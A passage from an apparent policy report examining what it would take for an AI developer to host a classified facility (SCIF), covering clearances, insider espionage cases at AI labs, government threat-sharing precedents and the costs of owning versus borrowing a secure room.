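| Cleared staff | Engineers and researchers, under the 2026 agreement | Employees on collateral and SCI contracts |
| SCIF at its own offices | Recruiting people to build, accredit and run SCIFs; no confirmation that one is open | Has asked for SCIF experience; no confirmation that it has or plans one |
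| Models on classified networks | Agreed with the Department of War in February 2026 | Told to hand its Pentagon work to another provider; court case continuing |

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a complication because cleared companies must report changes of ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust elects most of the directors, and strategic business partners own most of the non-voting shares. This structure should limit the influence of foreign shareholders, which is DCSA's concern. It also gives DCSA more reason to examine the founders and trustees, any of whom would count as a foreign interest if they were not US citizens or nationals.

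### Other developers and classified clouds

The Pentagon also agreed to run xAI's Grok model on its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg. xAI became part of SpaceX the same month. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the government's national security programme in 2025. SpaceX launches spy satellites, so it almost certainly has clearances and secure rooms, but its AI engineers would need their own clearances and a need-to-know to use those rooms. If the AI business is still a separate legal entity, it would also need a facility clearance.

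Google and Microsoft present a similar difficulty. Both have sold cloud computing to the government for years, and a secure room for that business may be across the country from the people who protect the company's AI models.

A developer's models can also handle classified data in a building that belongs to neither the developer nor the government. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, announced a plan with the contractor Leidos to run its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) notes that the two companies had not yet signed definitive agreements. Leidos would handle accreditation, which a commercial cloud company isn't set up to do. Such a data centre might run a developer's software without giving its security engineers the place they need to read and discuss reports.

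### Secret reviews in mid-2026

The White House order of June 2026 called for a classified process to assess AI models' cyber capabilities. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on "secret safety measures". Lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". A second version of the article, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), said many details of the process were confidential.

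The August reports don't establish that developers were receiving classified results, because journalists use "secret" and "confidential" in their ordinary sense as well as for classification levels. An agency can share an unclassified finding under a nondisclosure agreement, and the company's engineers can then read it at their desks.

The government has also restricted AI models without classifying them. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and that Anthropic took both offline. Such an order can disrupt a company more than any classified report would, but the company doesn't need a SCIF to comply.

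### Spies in the office

The best-documented espionage case is at OpenAI. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes it, mainly from the criminal complaint. On 30 September 2026, the company found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded an engineer near it about half a dozen times that month, although he had no permission to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which recorded him checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

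AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, adds details from a court filing. The engineer, a Saudi national, had used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with any recordings. The allegations would fit either an ambitious employee looking for an advantage in his next job or a spy working for a state. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

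Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices also told Reuters that staff had been warning managers about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Most of the company's code was in one shared store, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights. One of the sources said that in August 2026, before the company found the device, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

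The developers have also been hiring counterintelligence specialists. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The totals probably depend on how Revelio classifies job titles, so the increase is more informative than the exact numbers.

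Some of the former intelligence officials recruited by AI developers were very senior. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at NSA, to an advisory council. They know how foreign intelligence services operate and whom to contact in Washington, but they can't share classified information from their old jobs with uncleared colleagues.

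In November 2026, the Financial Times described changes to the companies' offices, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices and separated private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

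It isn't clear what a tented space is. It could be an enclosure that blocks sound or radio signals, or just a screened-off group of desks. Either way, it would be a SCIF only if an intelligence agency had accredited it. These measures make sense even without classified work, because a company has its own reasons to keep visitors and most employees away from its research.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its staff strictly and monitors for insider risks. In its stock market filing, the company reported that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

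### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most sensitive exchange between the developers and the government so far seems to have started with the developers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), the US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

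The companies made these discoveries with their own models, so the findings would not normally be classified initially, however dangerous they were. The government's response could be classified, and a list of the military systems that use a weakened algorithm would be an obvious candidate. The researchers who discovered the weakness might then be unable to read the government's assessment of its potential damage.

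The discoveries have also made the companies more attractive targets. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

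Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. She argued that they would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise. That suggests they don't get enough of either, although NSA says it is already working with the laboratories on defence. Both could be true if most of NSA's help is unclassified, or if only a few cleared people receive the classified part and can't pass it on to the engineers running the network.

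## What hosting a SCIF would demand of an AI developer

An AI developer that opened a SCIF would have to reorganise much of its security work around a room that most of its security staff couldn't enter. A hypothetical developer, for example, has 45 US citizens and 15 foreign nationals on its security team. They work together in an open-plan office on two rented floors of a San Francisco tower. The developer has no government contracts or facility clearance. It wants a 600-square-foot SCIF where intelligence officers can brief its engineers on foreign intelligence services and the engineers can read classified findings from a government test of its network.

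### From sponsor to first briefing

The plan is most likely to fail at the start, when the developer looks for a sponsor. An agency would have to decide both that the government needs these engineers to have the information and that the developer's office is the right place to keep it. It could easily agree to the first and refuse the second. If the agency has only one warning to deliver, it can invite three engineers to a government building and take the papers back after the meeting, in which case the developer would get a non-possessing clearance and no SCIF.

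Agencies have also been sharing less classified information of this kind. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the inspectors general of seven departments and offices, reports that the Defense Department, which includes NSA, shared no classified "indicators" (technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from) with private companies in 2023 or 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, shared none in 2024.

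The inspectors may have counted narrowly. GAO's September 2023 *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes a Pentagon centre that shares threat information with companies at both classified and unclassified levels. NSA has since said it is working with the AI labs. Even so, an agency that mostly shares unclassified information would need a special reason to sponsor a SCIF.

MITRE found that contractors' difficulties came mostly from how officials applied the rules and rarely from gaps in law or policy. This developer has a more basic problem, because it wants access to classified information mainly to protect itself.

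The ownership review might take most of a year, but the developer could probably get through it by answering each objection with a change to an agreement or to somebody's role. For example, if a foreign state fund owned 4% of the company and had no board seat, a board resolution could address its stake. If one of the two founders were French, the company could formally exclude him from classified information, as long as he wasn't the chief executive.

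The 15 foreign nationals couldn't have access to SCI without a rare exception. Some of the 45 citizens would probably not want a government investigation into their private lives, and the agency would limit the number of places. Suppose it offers eight. The people who run the systems an attacker would want are more useful in the room than senior managers, so the developer could choose the head of security, a deputy and six engineers who between them look after logins, the storage of model weights, the software build system and incident response.

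A rented office would make the project more expensive but would not necessarily stop it. The landlord would have to cooperate, and the developer could keep all its classified papers in safes so that guards could more easily meet the required alarm response time. It could start with paper documents and discussions and add classified computers later. It would still probably wait one to two years, or longer, between finding a sponsor and holding its first briefing in the SCIF.

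### How the team's work would change

The team would be divided into eight cleared engineers and managers and 52 uncleared colleagues. If four people were on call for incidents at any time and managers drew up the rota without regard to clearances, about 56% of the time no cleared person would be on call. To keep one cleared person on call at all times, each of the eight would have to serve one week in eight, while each uncleared colleague would serve about one week in 17. The cleared person on call could also answer the SCIF's alarm at night.

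During a two-hour briefing, the company's best-informed engineers would have no phones, live logs or dashboards, and colleagues outside couldn't reach them directly. They couldn't use the company's own AI models to help with a long technical report unless the agency had authorised a classified computer that ran one. If an officer asked whether a server had behaved oddly in March, someone would have to leave the room, look it up and come back. The team would need a colleague at the door who could interrupt if an attack began.

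The open-plan office makes secrecy harder after the briefing too. An engineer who walks out of the SCIF and immediately asks for one server's logs shows everyone nearby which server to look at. The developer could make the connection less obvious by holding SCIF sessions at the same time every week, whether or not there was news. It would also need an ordinary meeting room for unclassified follow-up, so that the cleared engineers didn't have to work out in front of 50 people what they could safely say.

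The developer would need the government's agreement for some decisions that its office manager used to make. Guards would have to respond within a set time for the SCIF to stay open, so before switching to a cheaper guard company, the developer would have to check that it could meet the deadline. The developer would also have to consult the accrediting official before moving a wall or running a new cable beside the SCIF.

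DCSA and the agency that accredited the SCIF would both send inspectors. DCSA's inspectors could also visit other parts of the site, so a developer might want to cover any whiteboards showing unreleased research before they arrive.

The new reporting duties would affect people who never enter the SCIF. At present, a developer that suspects a foreign intelligence service of attacking it can usually consult its lawyers before deciding whether to call the FBI. Once cleared, it would have to report promptly, so even uncleared managers who handle incidents would need to know the rule. Cleared engineers would also have to accept that their employer must report adverse information about them, and some good candidates might turn down a cleared role for that reason.

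### One finding, from the SCIF to a repair

Suppose a government team tests the developer's network with the developer's permission and reaches the servers that store the model weights. The team gets in through the servers' remote-management software, using a technique copied from a foreign intelligence service. NSA learned of the technique from a compartmented source, so the team's report on the test is SCI. Two cleared engineers read it in the SCIF.

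They first want to know whether the foreign service has already used the same route. According to the report, the technique leaves a distinctive string of characters in the logs, but the string is classified. If an engineer types it into the company's ordinary log search, she causes a data spill. She can't ask an uncleared colleague to search for it either.

If the SCIF has an authorised computer with an approved way to import files, a cleared employee can bring in the developer's logs and search them there. She should copy logs from many systems, because requesting only the storage servers' logs would reveal which systems mattered. If the SCIF handles only paper, the developer may have to give its logs to the agency, and the developer's lawyers will want to know what customer data the logs contain.

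To make the repair, somebody must turn off remote management on all the storage servers and replace the passwords and keys that an intruder could have taken. But the engineer who runs those servers is Canadian and can't read the report. The work would also stop a training run for six hours, and the run's manager wants to know why it can't wait until the weekend.

"I can't tell you" is a poor answer to give the person who approves a repair, especially the third time. She may approve the work on trust or delay it, and a delay could be reasonable given what she knows. The cleared engineers shouldn't invent a false reason, because she might use it to decide that a smaller repair is enough.

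The developer can settle this problem before it receives any findings. Its chief executive, who needs a clearance anyway, could authorize two cleared security managers to jointly order urgent changes, up to an agreed cost, without explaining them. More expensive changes would go to the chief executive, who could hear the reason. Requiring two people would make it harder for a dishonest employee to weaken a system and claim the reason is classified.

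The Canadian engineer could still make the wrong repair. If he knows only that remote management is a problem, he might turn off its web page and leave another way in. Telling him what the repair must achieve would help, for example that no machine outside a short list can connect to the management software. He can test that himself without knowing how the government team got in. The team could then repeat its attack to check the repair.

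Employees without clearances still need instructions they are allowed to read, but the cleared engineers can't just paraphrase the classified report and decide that the result is unclassified. The best time to ask for an unclassified version is during the briefing, while the officer who knows the source is in the room, although the officer may need another agency's permission to release it. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, one Treasury Department office already rewrites intelligence about cyber threats at an unclassified level, and the department's intelligence analysts check it before it goes to the financial industry.

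The developer and the agency could save more time by agreeing in advance on a list of ordinary instructions, such as "replace every key for this system" or "turn off remote management on these servers", that the cleared engineers could send without further review. The agency would have to set limits, because an unusual combination of harmless instructions might reveal what the report said. Regular maintenance would make the instructions less revealing. If the developer replaces its keys every month, an outsider would learn very little from one extra replacement.

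The agency could also clear the system's owner if she is a US citizen. The FBI authorised only 12 clearances for sharing cyber threats with people in private companies in 2023 and 19 in 2024, and seven of the 19 were still under investigation when the inspectors general reported. In some operational circumstances, the FBI also gives people short-term access after a shorter background check, which might allow the right engineer to help during an attack.

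A case from 2010 shows that a classified briefing can lead to an ordinary repair. KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012), an NPR story, describes the meeting between US officials and the heads of companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard. The officials warned that an attacker could permanently disable a computer by changing its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but hadn't realised that anyone could use it this way. They fixed it by changing the configuration of their computers.

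The executives had Top Secret clearances for one day, and the story doesn't suggest that their companies needed SCIFs. The repair was probably easier to order because the flaw was already known and the briefing mainly made fixing it more urgent. In the hypothetical case, the flaw is new to the developer, so the engineers need to know more of what the report contains before they can act.

### What happened in other industries

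The closest precedent for the developer's plan is Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a government programme that gave companies classified indicators. Most of the indicators went to service providers that protected other companies, but a company could also join to defend only its own network. *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that few companies managed to join.

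Applicants needed cleared staff, a cleared facility and approved computer systems, and the checks could take eight months. By March 2014, 22 companies had signed agreements to take part, but most didn't have the required security. The department had enrolled no new service provider or self-protecting company since taking over the programme in February 2013. Two providers were operating, and their customers were all in defence, energy or communications.

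The information was also sometimes disappointing. Officials sent 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, but one provider complained that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. CISA stopped adding new classified indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to GAO, and closed the programme in December 2023. According to IC OIG, CISA had concluded that classified indicators were "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted".

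This is strong evidence against building a SCIF to receive a regular feed of suspicious addresses, but weaker evidence against building one for briefings, because a warning about a company's own servers is unlikely to be available elsewhere. Also, only one of the two providers complained about quality.

Banks have received more targeted help without having their own secure rooms. In April 2013, after attacks had disrupted online banking for most of a year, the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances. It brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference on who was responsible, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2013). The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also shared 130,000 internet addresses used in the attacks with 129 other countries, so the addresses could evidently be shared much more widely than the information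 about who was responsible. Reuters didn't report whether the briefing helped the banks stop any attacks.

Clearances have often limited who could use classified information. Transportation officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could attend some classified briefings. According to Nextgov's *Survey* (2020), the Federal Reserve Board said that requiring SCI clearances for every recipient "limits the ability to implement actionable intelligence quickly and efficiently". A SCIF at a bank would give cleared recipients somewhere to meet, but it would not allow them to share the information with the uncleared colleagues they needed to instruct.

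People who work on power grid security have mostly asked the government to declassify more. The National Commission on Grid Resilience wanted utilities to have more access to threat information and called for "a profound overhaul" of how they receive classified warnings, Utility Dive reported. Jim Robb, head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, told a congressional hearing, "We don't need to know the origins", according to Daily Energy Insider's *Energy grid experts see need for more information sharing with government*. He also wanted critical staff to be cleared more easily, so he evidently thought unclassified warnings alone weren't enough.

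The government has repeatedly promised to release more threat intelligence. An order from President Biden told spy agencies to use the lowest possible classification and to make "robust use of tearlines", according to American Banker's *Biden orders spy agencies to share more cyber-threat intel with banks*. A tearline marks off the part of an intelligence report that can be shared more widely. In 2025 GAO described plans by CISA and others to make it easier to declassify and share the unclassified parts of threat indicators. If those plans work, the developer will need its SCIF less often.

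### Arguments for and against hosting

A SCIF would not secure the developer's model weights. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote its SCIF specifications to protect the government's SCI. The weights would stay on servers elsewhere, and a thief could copy them over the network without going near the SCIF. Moving the weights into the SCIF wouldn't solve this, because the developer couldn't run its public services from an isolated classified system. The SCIF could make the weights safer only if somebody learned something there that led to fixing a weakness outside it.

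An on-site SCIF could get warnings to engineers faster by letting them start work within minutes of a briefing, but travel is often a small part of the delay. One organisation outside the federal government told GAO that the FBI had briefed it about five months after the threat was identified. An on-site SCIF would probably have saved it a day at most. That day would matter if an intruder was already copying files, so the case for an on-site SCIF is strongest for attacks in progress.

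Regular contact is a better reason to have the room. Of the 21 organisations GAO consulted, 20 said strong relationships helped them share threat information, and 13 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem. Two-thirds of them were federal agencies, so the numbers mostly reflect the government's view. Officers who visited the developer every week would learn how its network worked and which details its engineers needed. However, they could build much of that relationship in an unclassified meeting room, and NSA already runs a centre for working with companies on cyber defence.

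Discussion of the context behind a warning is harder to replace. Carnegie Endowment (2018), writing about banks, criticised the government for relying on "low-context" tearlines and irregular classified briefings. Robb's view that the grid doesn't need to know where a warning came from seems to conflict with this criticism, but both can be right. An engineer can block an address without knowing who uses it. But to decide whether to rebuild 400 servers or only ten, she needs a briefing where she can ask how patient the intruder is and what he did in other networks.

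The demand on the eight cleared people's time is a stronger objection to hosting a SCIF than the price of construction, which matters little to a company that spends heavily on computing. They would spend hours on alarms, records, escorts and inspections, and they are the people the developer most needs when something goes wrong. The developer could hire former security staff from contractors to do most of the administration, but those hires couldn't replace the cleared engineers in a technical discussion.

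The split between cleared and uncleared staff could also damage trust in the team. Uncleared engineers might assume that their colleagues are hiding something important even when a briefing contained nothing significant. The developer could reduce resentment by explaining how it chose which staff to clear and by making sure that promotion didn't depend on a clearance. It couldn't remove the problem, because some people would know more than their managers.

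Excluding foreign staff would be especially awkward. AI developers have already faced nationality limits, such as the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later, the government let the company release one of them to a small group of defenders (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The limits on SCI would affect far fewer people, and the 15 foreign nationals could still repair systems from unclassified instructions. But if one of them is the only expert on a system, the discussion in the SCIF will be worse without that person. The developer could train a citizen as a deputy, which it should probably do anyway in case the expert leaves.

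A developer would find it difficult to avoid depending on the agency that sponsors its SCIF. If the agency loses interest or falls out with the developer, the developer could lose both its clearance and the room. A developer might also hesitate to criticise an agency that warns it about attacks. A second agency with its own reason to share information would reduce the risk, but it would have to accept the SCIF that the first agency sponsored.

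A SCIF could also attract spies. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about state threats, says foreign governments target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The developer is therefore already a target, and a few classified reports might not make it much more attractive than its model weights already do. The reports could still interest a foreign intelligence service that wanted to learn how the United States had been watching it. The developer can limit the attraction by returning reports as soon as its engineers finish with them.

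A SCIF could also make officials less careful about what they classify. If the developer can always receive SCI, the agency has less reason to prepare a version that everyone can read, and uncleared engineers could get less information than before. The developer should try to have its agreement with the sponsor require an unclassified summary of every briefing, although the agency would probably insist on exceptions.

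### Owning or borrowing the room

The choice between owning a SCIF and borrowing one depends heavily on how often the engineers need to meet. Some invented round numbers illustrate the comparison. Building the developer's own SCIF might cost $60,000 a year when spread over ten years, with extra staff, guards and upkeep adding $300,000 a year. Sending three engineers to Washington might cost $20,000 per trip, including their lost working hours, while a visit to a government building in San Francisco might cost $2,000.

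| Briefings a year | Own SCIF | Government building in San Francisco | Government building in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $360,000 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 18 | $360,000 | $36,000 | $360,000 |
| 52 | $360,000 | $104,000 | $1,040,000 |

On these figures, the developer's own room costs less than flying to Washington only with more than 18 briefings a year, or about one every three weeks. Even with weekly briefings, it costs far more than using a local government room. The developer would have to justify the extra cost by the time saved during attacks or by better discussions on site.

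Borrowing an agency's room has drawbacks that the table leaves out. An engineer who finds something in the logs late in the afternoon may have to wait until the next day to discuss it with someone who has read the report. The agency may also need its room for something else. If the briefing is in Washington, the engineers who attend are a flight away from the colleagues who have to make the repair.

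If the developer borrowed a room instead of hosting a SCIF, it would avoid the alarm, the extra guards and the inspections, but would still mostly face the two-tier team, the new reporting duties and the problem of writing unclassified instructions. It could also find out whether the briefings led to useful repairs before paying for construction. A year of frequent visits to a borrowed room, with several delayed because the room was full, would give its sponsor a much better case for a SCIF on site than a forecast could.
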